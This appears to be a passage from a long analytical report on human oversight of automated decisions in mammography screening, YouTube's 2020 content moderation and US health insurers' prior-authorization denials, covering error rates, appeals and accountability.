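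A flag from the software is useful only if radiologists take it seriously. *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports the results of ScreenTrustCAD's consensus discussions. When only one radiologist had flagged an image, the panel recalled the woman 14.2% of the time, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. When only the software had flagged it, the panel recalled 4.6%, and 22% of those had cancer. That works out to about one cancer found per 100 flags from the software and one per 200 from a lone radiologist, although the panel was about three times as likely to act on the radiologist's flag.

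The panel may have mistrusted the software, or the software may have detected signs that radiologists find hard to see. Either way, the trial probably understates what the software could contribute. Follow-up will show how many women later developed cancer after the panel dismissed the software's flag.

Second readers were similarly ready to disagree in an experiment by Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists read images on which either a colleague or a program had already marked suspicious areas. Final accuracy was lower when the program had read first, 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised so many false alarms. After adjusting for how often the first reader was right, however, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the program first, mainly because the radiologists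 removed its false alarms. They also dismissed 13 correct flags. They corrected more errors when they knew who had read first, 19.1% against 13.6%.

Radiologists seem much less critical when the software finds nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham experiment in which ten readers looked at 60 cases, first unaided and six weeks later with AI. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the software had missed. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less often and for shorter periods. But readers made fewer false alarms with AI than without it on healthy women's images that the software had wrongly marked, possibly because a mark with a low score reassured them.

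The experiment was small, and nearly a quarter of its cases were cancers that the software had missed, a far higher share than any radiologist sees at work. In MASAI, sensitivity rose overall, so any loss from relying on the software was smaller than the gain. But the losses and gains affect different women. A radiologist in MASAI also reads low-scoring images alone, and those are the images where the lack of a warning from the software is most likely to mislead her.

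Radiologists may come to rely more on the software over time. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain the drop. If radiologists lost skill in the same way, the single reading would become less reliable after the programme had given up the second reading.

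### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Screening also finds cancers that would never have harmed the woman. This overdiagnosis occurs even without software, and it leads to treatment she did not need. A British expert panel put the rate at 11% to 19%, depending on the method (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*).

Software may increase overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The main worry is about in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. In PRAIM, screening with software found one additional cancer per 1,000 women. In-situ cancers made up 0.6 of that increase, and the rise in invasive cancers was small enough that it could be due to chance. In MASAI's interim analysis, the AI group had 41 more cancers than the control group, and in-situ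 cancers accounted for 22 of them (60 versus 38).

Across the full MASAI trial, most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Bertolaccini and colleagues take this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, although small, slow-growing invasive tumours can also be overdiagnosed. The interval cancers also suggest a benefit, since fewer of them were invasive in the AI group (75 against 89) and fewer were large (38 against 48), but the researchers present these figures only as a description.

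The usual accuracy measures can't distinguish overdiagnosis from useful early detection. An overdiagnosed cancer raises the detection rate and the sensitivity, and it doesn't count as a false positive because the biopsy does show cancer. The next screening round is a better test. If the software finds dangerous cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer of them in the same women two years later. If they find just as many, a good part of the increase in detection was probably overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that none of MASAI's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

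### Why screening can learn from its mistakes

Even with these doubts, the evidence for human review is much better here than in Michigan or Allegheny County. An important reason is that most dangerous mistakes are eventually discovered. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the woman will usually become ill and receive a diagnosis, which the programme can trace back to her images. But when a hotline screener closes a case, nobody may ever find out what happened to the child.

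Screening programmes also count both missed cancers and false alarms. Software that flagged every mammogram would do well on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but badly on recalls. Michigan, by contrast, rechecked only the people it had accused of fraud.

The readers are specialists who examine the original images, and PRAIM's radiologists had training in what the tags and warnings meant before using them. The programmes also had more than one reader. MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD compared the software with a second radiologist, who mostly agrees with the first, so a trained human still looked at the images if the software failed.

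Learning this way takes years. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its interval-cancer results came out in January 2026. Many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University. Meanwhile, the software changes. During PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying models three times. In the Norwegian data, 93.5% of screen-detected cancers get a score of 10 from a newer version of Transpara, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score did not rise. Ciurescu and colleagues found that the accuracy of such software varies so much between studies that each screening programme should test its own locally before using it. Since updates can change the results, programmes should probably repeat the test after each major update.

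### Who answers for a missed cancer

Suppose the software gives a woman's images a score of 9, one radiologist passes them, and a year later her doctor finds a tumour that was visible on them. Under double reading, two radiologists would have had to explain what they saw, and the second reading might have caught the tumour. The one radiologist who read the images can answer for her own reading but not for the lack of a second, which resulted from the programme's threshold and the score produced by the developer's software. In Sánchez's comparison, an identified clinician is accountable for an unaided diagnosis, whereas accountability for one made with software is spread across developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it.

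The trials did not address who would have to pay compensation. Eisemann and colleagues want guidelines to define when AI-supported reading may replace double reading, and say the legal implications still need assessment. The answer will differ between countries, but the difficulties a claim would face are foreseeable.

The woman would normally have to show that a competent reader would have recalled her before she could blame the radiologist. If she blamed the programme instead, she would have to argue that a single reading was an unreasonable choice. That is harder now that a large randomised trial has found no significant rise in interval cancers and Italy's national guidelines suggest using software to choose between one reader and two, as Bertolaccini and colleagues report. She might also have to prove that a second radiologist would have spotted the tumour, without a second reading as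 evidence. One missed tumour would hardly prove that the developer's software is defective, since every reader misses some.

A radiologist who dismisses a warning from PRAIM's safety net is in the same position as a hotline supervisor who closes a high-risk case. If she is wrong, the file may show that she overruled the software. Fear of blame could push radiologists to accept more warnings and recall more healthy women. This does not seem to have happened so far, since they dismissed 1,156 warnings during the study, about half of the total. Nobody yet knows how many of those warnings were correct.

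The programme is best placed to answer for its decision to drop a reading, because it sets the threshold and is the only party that sees both the recalls and the interval cancers that follow. It would need to keep each woman's score, the software version and the threshold in force that day. A woman would also need to know that a reading might have been dropped before she could ask about it. The German sites told women that they used AI, but the examination feels no different, and a normal result does not show whether one or two radiologists looked at the images.

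## YouTube in 2020: human review moved from before removal to after it

In the breast screening trials, at least one radiologist still read every woman's images. YouTube, which removes millions of videos every quarter, went further in March 2020. It sent many moderators home because of the pandemic and let software remove some videos that no human had checked. Uploaders could still appeal to a human, so human review of those videos came after removal instead of before it.

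### What changed

YouTube's software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and a moderator then decides whether to remove them. Each quarter, moderators find that millions of flagged videos do not break the rules, according to the company's August 2020 statement *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*.

On 16 March, YouTube announced that software would start removing some content without prior human review. In the announcement, quoted in Techdirt's *YouTube Warns That, Thanks To Covid-19, It's Handing Over More Content Moderation*, YouTube warned that some removals would be wrong and that appeals would take longer. It also promised not to issue strikes for these removals unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules. Strikes are penalties that can eventually lead YouTube to remove an uploader's whole channel.

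The table compares the quarter in which the change began, the first full quarter under it, and a quarter two years later, after moderators had returned. The figures originate in YouTube's enforcement reports. Removals in 2020 come from Tubefilter (2020), that year's appeals and reinstatements from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the later quarter's figures from Google (2022).

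| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 removals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as a share of appeals | Reinstated per 1,000 removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 27 | 41,000 | 25% | 7 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 29 | 161,000 | 49% | 14 |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 48 | 29,000 | 11% | 5 |

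Removals rose by 87% from one quarter to the next, and reinstatements almost quadrupled. The change in review may not explain the whole rise in removals. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 9.0 million videos in the same quarter of 2019, when its moderators were at work.

In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. The newspaper reported that a "significant proportion" of the extra videos removed had broken no rules (Barker and Murphy, 2020). Mohan said that humans make more nuanced decisions about hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment (reposted in Low, 2020).

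### Choosing a threshold when no human checks first

YouTube described its choice as between under-enforcement and over-enforcement. It could have limited removals to what the remaining moderators could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It chose to remove more videos automatically, knowing some would be harmless.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 videos and gives each a 30% chance of breaking the rules. If the scores are reliable, 300 break the rules and 700 don't. A perfect moderator would remove the 300 and leave the rest. Without a moderator, YouTube can leave up all 1,000 and miss the 300, or remove all 1,000 and take down 700 harmless ones. Removing them all is better only if leaving up a harmful video is more than about 2.3 times as bad as removing a harmless one (700/300).

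More generally, let p be the chance that a video breaks the rules, H the harm of leaving up a video that does, and W the harm of removing one that doesn't. Removal does less expected harm when

p·H > (1 − p)·W

so the software should remove a video when p is above W/(W + H). If the two mistakes are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. If leaving up a harmful video is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%, and if a wrongful removal is three times as bad, it rises to 75%.

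A flagging threshold that works well with moderators can be far too low without them. When a human checks every flag, a false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time, so it makes sense to flag a video even if it is probably harmless. If the company keeps the same threshold after sending the moderators home, each false alarm removes somebody's video.

The formula also gives a reason to treat types of content differently. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where it considered missed violations especially harmful. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The child-safety rules also cover dares and challenges that might endanger minors, so many of the videos at risk of wrongful removal were probably ordinary stunts.

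YouTube can restore a video, but it can't undo the harm to people who have already watched a dangerous one. This favours removal when in doubt. YouTube also made wrongful removals less harmful by withholding strikes. But Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) acknowledges that algorithms can't always tell terrorist propaganda from human rights footage. A low threshold for removing suspected extremism therefore puts evidence of atrocities at risk, and an activist may need that evidence online long before anyone reviews her appeal.

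Sending moderators home also made it harder to check whether the threshold was right. YouTube normally uses their verdicts to train the software and to measure how often its flags are wrong. Appeals also produce verdicts, but only on videos whose uploaders objected.

### What the appeals show

In the second quarter of 2020, fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and about half of those appeals succeeded. That success rate can't be applied to all removals, because people with a good case were probably more likely to appeal. If the reinstatements were justified, at least about 1.4% of all removals were wrong, and the true share could be much higher.

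The change between the two quarters is more informative. Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals, but their success rate doubled. Appeals rose by 159,000 and reinstatements by 120,000, as if three-quarters of the additional appeals had succeeded. If people's reasons for appealing had stayed the same, the share of removals that were wrong would have roughly doubled.

Uploaders' reasons for appealing may well have changed, though. Those who received no strike had less to gain from an appeal, so the figures could understate the rise in errors. The quarters also overlap slightly, because uploaders have 30 days to appeal and the software started removing videos without human review in the last two weeks of March. And the totals combine removals with and without human review, so they don't give the software's own error rate.

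Many uploaders had little reason to object to a mistaken removal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. If one in ten of the 5.3 million additional removals was wrong, that would be 530,000 videos, more than three times the number reinstated. An error count of that size is plausible because moderators normally clear millions of flagged videos a quarter, but YouTube's figures can't confirm it.

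The success rate of appeals is hard to interpret. Before the change, YouTube's creator liaison, Matt Koval, said a very high rate would suggest many wrongful removals and a very low one would suggest that YouTube never corrected its mistakes (Tubefilter, March 2020). In 2022, only 11% of appeals succeeded, but uploaders appealed far more often than in early 2020. The software may have become more accurate, or more people with weak cases may have appealed.

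Appeals against removals also don't reveal harmful videos that stay up, just as appeals at Marta's agency don't reveal wrongful grants. If YouTube had chosen under-enforcement in 2020, its appeal figures would probably have looked excellent while more harmful videos stayed up.

YouTube estimates how much it misses by having reviewers judge the videos in a random sample of views. In the second quarter of 2025, 0.14% to 0.15% of views went to videos that broke the rules, up from 0.10% to 0.12% in the first quarter. This audit covers only violations that YouTube missed, not videos it removed by mistake. It also leaves out spam and gives little weight to harmful videos that few people watch.

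Google measures accuracy more fully for Maps than for YouTube. On Maps, humans check a random sample of user contributions, and they found that 88% of the automated decisions were correct. For YouTube, Google's indicator of accuracy in the same report is the share of views that go to harmful videos, which would not get worse if the software removed thousands of harmless ones. A careful check of 1,000 randomly chosen removals would estimate the share that were wrongful to within about three percentage points.

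### The right to complain in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. The right extends to people who reported a post that the platform left up, so complaints can now reveal content wrongly left up as well as content wrongly removed. But only 5,782 of the 489,532 complaints that YouTube received from EU users in the first half of 2025 were about content it had left up.

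Software detected the content in 98.8% of the 42.9 million moderation actions for which Google reports a detection method. Humans may have confirmed some of those decisions, so the figure does not measure how many decisions software made alone.

YouTube reversed 56% of the decisions it ruled on after a complaint. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) puts the figure at 30% across all platforms since the law took effect. YouTube's rate is higher partly because most of its reversals, at least 123,000, concerned limits on advertising income. YouTube imposed 264,579 such limits in the same period. The two counts may not cover the same videos, but YouTube seems to have reversed close to half of these limits, or more. Creators who lose income have a good reason to complain, so complaints probably uncover a larger share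 of the errors in these decisions than in removals of videos with no views. Appeals against removals succeed much less often. Google's *Transparency Report* counts 369,398 of them worldwide in one later quarter, of which 13% led to reinstatement.

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from leaving those decisions to software alone. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that this doesn't oblige a human to look at every complaint. They read the article as requiring supervision of the system as a whole, citing the law's preamble, which makes complaint "systems" subject to human review. The wording leaves room for doubt, because in the text published by Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the ban on purely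 automated means applies to the "decisions" that platforms send to complainants, which suggests some human involvement in each one.

Griffin and Stallman also think that having a human review every complaint would do little good. Moderators already work fast, under quotas, and more cases would lead them to approve more of the software's decisions without checking. Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller, better-paid group of experts examine representative samples and correct the system. This would produce an estimate of wrongful removals, which appeals can't provide, but it wouldn't restore a particular person's video. They think people who lose their whole account, however, should generally be able to talk to a human.

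"Appropriately qualified" presumably includes understanding the language. In the first half of 2025, only six of YouTube's moderators had reviewed at least ten videos in Slovak, and none had done so in Maltese, though Google says it sometimes uses translation tools. The Slovak group digiQ has taken many cases of alleged hate speech, from several platforms, to an outside body. That body disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases where it saw the content.

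That body is Appeals Centre Europe, one of nine that the DSA allows to settle disputes out of court. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. Users won 88% of them, but mostly by default because the platform had not sent the content. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 59% of cases. Users and campaign groups had chosen which cases to bring.

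According to an AFP story from October 2025, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, the centre at first received nothing from YouTube and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and in the year to March 2026 the centre reviewed 227 YouTube decisions to leave content up and overturned 121 of them. But its breakdown of reviewed removals covers Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, not YouTube, so it provides no independent check on the kind of error YouTube accepted in 2020.

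Users who win an out-of-court dispute don't always get the platform's decision changed. Google reports that out-of-court bodies reversed all 12 YouTube decisions on which they ruled in the first half of 2025, and that it implemented none of those rulings. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the outcome matched the recommendation of User Rights, a German dispute body where some of them work, in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta.

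### Who answers for the threshold

In 2020, YouTube's managers decided how many wrongful removals to accept, and a reviewer later decided whether to restore a particular video. Google says a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision reviews each appeal. If software alone removed the video, that reviewer is the first person to look at it. The reviewer may work for another company, since YouTube's moderation workforce of more than 8,600 full-time equivalents includes vendors and contractors.

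A contractor can restore a video but can't change the threshold that led to its removal. If the threshold is too low, she will keep seeing the same mistake, and a quota leaves her little time to report the pattern. Her employer also may not want to tell an important client that its settings are wrong.

Article 20 keeps the platform responsible for how it handles complaints, even when it outsources the work. But the uploader can use an appeal only to argue that her own video followed the rules, not that YouTube should demand more certainty before removing any video of that type. Appeals Centre Europe also rules only on individual disputes and leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. The platform usually wrote the rule as well, since the European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms.

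Regulators are better placed to question the threshold. Hughes (2026) explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the DSA also obliges platforms to identify and reduce systemic risks, and that patterns in individual disputes can help reveal them. Hughes runs Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in the value of its data, and those disputes are not a random sample. A regulator would also need the thresholds for each type of content and error rates from random samples of removed and remaining videos. YouTube warned uploaders in March 2020 that it would make more mistakes, and it admitted in August that it had. But its August statement gave neither the thresholds nor an estimate of how many wrongful removals nobody had appealed.

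## US health insurance: clinicians sign denials and appeals come after

US health insurers normally have people review denials both before and after they take effect. YouTube, by comparison, moved human review of some removals from before to after in 2020. At an insurer, a clinician has to approve a denial made on medical grounds, and a patient who disagrees can appeal. The two reviews may still add little protection, because few patients appeal, and at one large insurer the clinician's review took about a second per claim.

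### Who has to agree to a denial

Insurers often pay for expensive care only if they have approved it in advance, a procedure called prior authorization. The patient's doctor sends a request, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary and covered by the plan.

The best figures come from Medicare Advantage. These are private plans that the government pays to cover people who would otherwise use Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled Americans. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99% of members need prior authorization for some services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary care. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*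 (2022), from the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, points out that insurers may also have a motive to refuse necessary care, because the government pays them a fixed amount per patient.

Only a clinician can refuse a request on medical grounds, but other staff or software can approve one. In the worked example, reviewing only refusals prevented more errors than any other arrangement, but the rule helps patients only if the clinician actually looks for mistakes.

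In Medicare Advantage, the insurer reviews the first appeal. If it upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. During these appeals, patients wait for the treatment, pay for it themselves or go without it.

Insurers can also refuse to pay for care that a patient has already received, leaving her with the bill. The best-known case of clinicians signing denials without reading them involves such claims.

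### Denials signed in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx at Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", lists tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna accepts each one. If a claim pairs a test or treatment with a diagnosis that isn't listed for it, the software turns the claim down. A Cigna doctor then signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50 denials.

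According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The denials took about 100 hours in total; at five minutes a claim, they would have taken 25,000. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that nobody was denied care because these reviews take place after treatment. Asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, the company called that description incorrect but declined to explain. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviews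 PxDx claims. Former Cigna doctors described the same practice, so the company's unexplained denial isn't very convincing.

None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. Muney said the list identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, including claims for care that was unnecessary or even harmful. A careful list could be right most of the time. But a doctor who signs every denial unread has a catch rate and a false override rate of zero, so her review doesn't change the software's error rate.

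The system saved money partly by making denials cheap. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, and former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests than to review and deny the claims, so the cost of a proper review had protected patients with small claims.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a nerve damage test without review. Company officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Full reviews of those claims would probably have cost more than they saved. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, the company would keep about 95% of the savings, before the cost of handling the appeals.

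Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the few who appealed. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed his doctor's suspicion of vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor apparently consulted his records but upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it.

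A doctor had signed his denial letter and so was formally accountable for the decision. But Cigna had written the list, and it sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The Maryland Insurance Administration said that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's claim review rules.

### A prediction that helps set the date of a review

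A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group raises a harder question, because the company says its doctors do review each case. Patients and the estates of deceased patients filed the suit in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care, in breach of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The patients had Medicare Advantage plans and were seeking post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that follows a hospital stay.

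UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) rejects the allegation. It describes nH Predict as a planning tool that uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a nursing facility and what help she will need afterwards. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 physician medical directors. The company says only these directors issue denials, after reviewing the patient's records and without relying on nH Predict.

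Even if all of that is true, the prediction could still affect who loses coverage. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay, although they can choose other dates. If the tool predicts a 14-day stay, a coordinator may schedule a review for about then, and may then refer the case to a physician. A patient with a longer predicted stay might not be reviewed for another week. The tool would then work as a form of routing, because it would influence when a case reaches a physician who can deny coverage, even if that physician never saw the prediction.

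The court may never decide whether the denials were medically justified. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) gives the amount members overpaid for their insurance as one measure of damages. On that theory, members paid partly for a human decision, so they overpaid if they didn't get one, even when the software was right.

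In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations on post-acute care, but not the tool's source code or data. These records may reveal more about the quality of the review than a list of who signed each decision, because physicians may not feel free to disagree with the tool if their managers judge them by how often they do.

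The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it started using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed.

Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise or whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class status. The case was then expected to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but the court has issued further scheduling orders since, so these dates may have changed.

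### What the appeals can and can't reveal

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part. According to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions they reconsidered. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, as with YouTube's uploaders, so the reversal rate likely overstates the share of all denials that were wrong.

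Insurers reversed 80.7% of the 11.5% of denials that were appealed, which is 9.3% of all denials, or about 380,000. They upheld another 2.2%, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. If every denial had been appealed, the share reversed would have been between 9.3%, if none of the additional appeals succeeded, and 97.8%, if all of them did. If a quarter had succeeded, it would have been about 31%.

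In general, if people appeal a share *a* of denials and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, the share of denials that would fall if everyone appealed lies between

a·r and 1 − a·(1 − r)

More appeals would narrow the range, while a higher success rate would raise both ends without narrowing it. These limits apply to reversals. An appeal can succeed against a correct denial or fail against a wrong one, so only an audit could measure the error rate.

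KFF's figures also combine decisions by software with decisions by people, so they can't show which makes more mistakes. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

Comparing insurers by their denial rates can mislead too. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest rate among the large insurers, while Elevance denied 4.2%, the lowest. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Elevance may require permission for more things that it nearly always approves.

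### Why the 2025 figure is lower

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2025. KFF compiled this figure differently from its earlier figure of 80.7%, so the difference may not reflect a real fall in the success rate.

The 2024 figure comes from counts that insurers submitted to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. For 2025, KFF collected percentages from the websites of the six largest insurers, whose plans in the analysis cover 69% of members. The appeals figure includes only standard requests, not urgent ones. Most importantly, insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so KFF weighted the insurers' percentages by membership instead.

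Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One receives 1,000 appeals and grants 90%, while the other receives ten and grants 40%. The success rate is 89.5% across all appeals, but 65% when the insurers' rates are averaged by membership. Weighting by membership probably affected the 2025 figure in a similar way, because it gives Kaiser Permanente far more influence than its few appeals would. Kaiser granted only 40% of appeals that year, and in 2024 its members had appealed just 1.6% of denials.

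The new data also can't be used to calculate limits like those for 2024, because they omit the share of denials that people appealed. CMS has proposed making insurers publish the counts.

### Nursing facilities and the June 2026 reports

In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's watchdog, published two reports on post-acute care, using June 2024 data from 19 Medicare Advantage insurers. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers two more intensive and expensive kinds of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the denial and appeal rates for all three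 kinds of care. The last two columns of the table use the formula above.

| Type of request | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share of denials that would fall if all were appealed | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
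| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Insurers denied requests for long-term hospitals more than five times as often as requests for nursing facilities, but a far smaller share of those denials were reversed on appeal. A high denial rate therefore does not necessarily come with a high reversal rate. The average Medicare payment was $43,000 for a long-term hospital stay and $16,000 for a nursing facility stay.

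The nursing facility figures are the most troubling because insurers reversed nearly every denial that patients appealed, including 97% of those by NaviHealth, which handled half of the requests. NaviHealth denied 14% of its requests, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves.

UnitedHealth says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before these decisions, and that naviHealth doesn't use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term hospitals. Yet Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term hospitals, higher rates than those of the insurers' own staff or other contractors. If the company's account is right, physicians issued all these denials without the tool's help, and the nursing facility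 reversals would be evidence against relying on a physician's signature rather than against the software.

An industry group, the Better Medicare Alliance (2026), replied that the data are from 2024 and that insurers have since dropped more than 15% of prior authorizations in Medicare Advantage. That could reduce wrongful denials, but it doesn't explain why insurers so rarely upheld the denials that patients contested.

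### Why insurers reverse their own denials

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The patient's doctor may have left out a test result and then sent it with the appeal. In that case, the denial was reasonable on the evidence the insurer had. Similarly, some of Michigan's fraud findings were reversed only after the claimant supplied new information. Whether or not the reviewer made a mistake, the patient waits longer for care. The first denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF.

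The insurer may also want to avoid independent review. If it upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees, that hurts its star rating, the government's public score for Medicare plans. When few people appeal, reversing the denial may be better for the insurer than taking that risk. The threat of outside review may equally make insurers read the file more carefully the second time.

Other kinds of insurance fit this explanation. In Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, an upheld denial doesn't automatically go to an outside reviewer. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid plans and 43% in marketplace plans, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. The comparison is only suggestive, because these plans cover different people and treatments. Still, it is a reason not to treat a low reversal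 rate as proof that denials are accurate, since the insurer may be less willing to admit mistakes.

### What an audit found

For its 2022 report, the inspector general's office drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for completed care, issued by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. After the auditors removed ineligible cases, 430 remained. Billing experts checked the files against Medicare's coverage rules. Where medical judgement was needed, a physician reviewed the records, and a panel of three physicians had to agree before the auditors counted a denied service as medically necessary.

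The auditors estimated that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's rules, or about 1,600 in that week. The sample included at most 250 of these denials, so the margin of error is at least roughly four percentage points. In 2018, appeals led insurers to reverse 86,193 of 1.5 million denials, or about 6%. The audit's estimate is about twice that, but far below the 75% of appeals that succeeded from 2014 to 2016, so the success rate of appeals would have greatly overstated the error rate of denials.

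The 13% is also an imprecise measure of error. The auditors had only the records insurers sent them. They also couldn't say whether CMS would consider all of these denials improper, because its guidance on insurers' own medical criteria was vague. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old at risk of falling because she had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that Medicare doesn't have. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare, so the rate may have changed.

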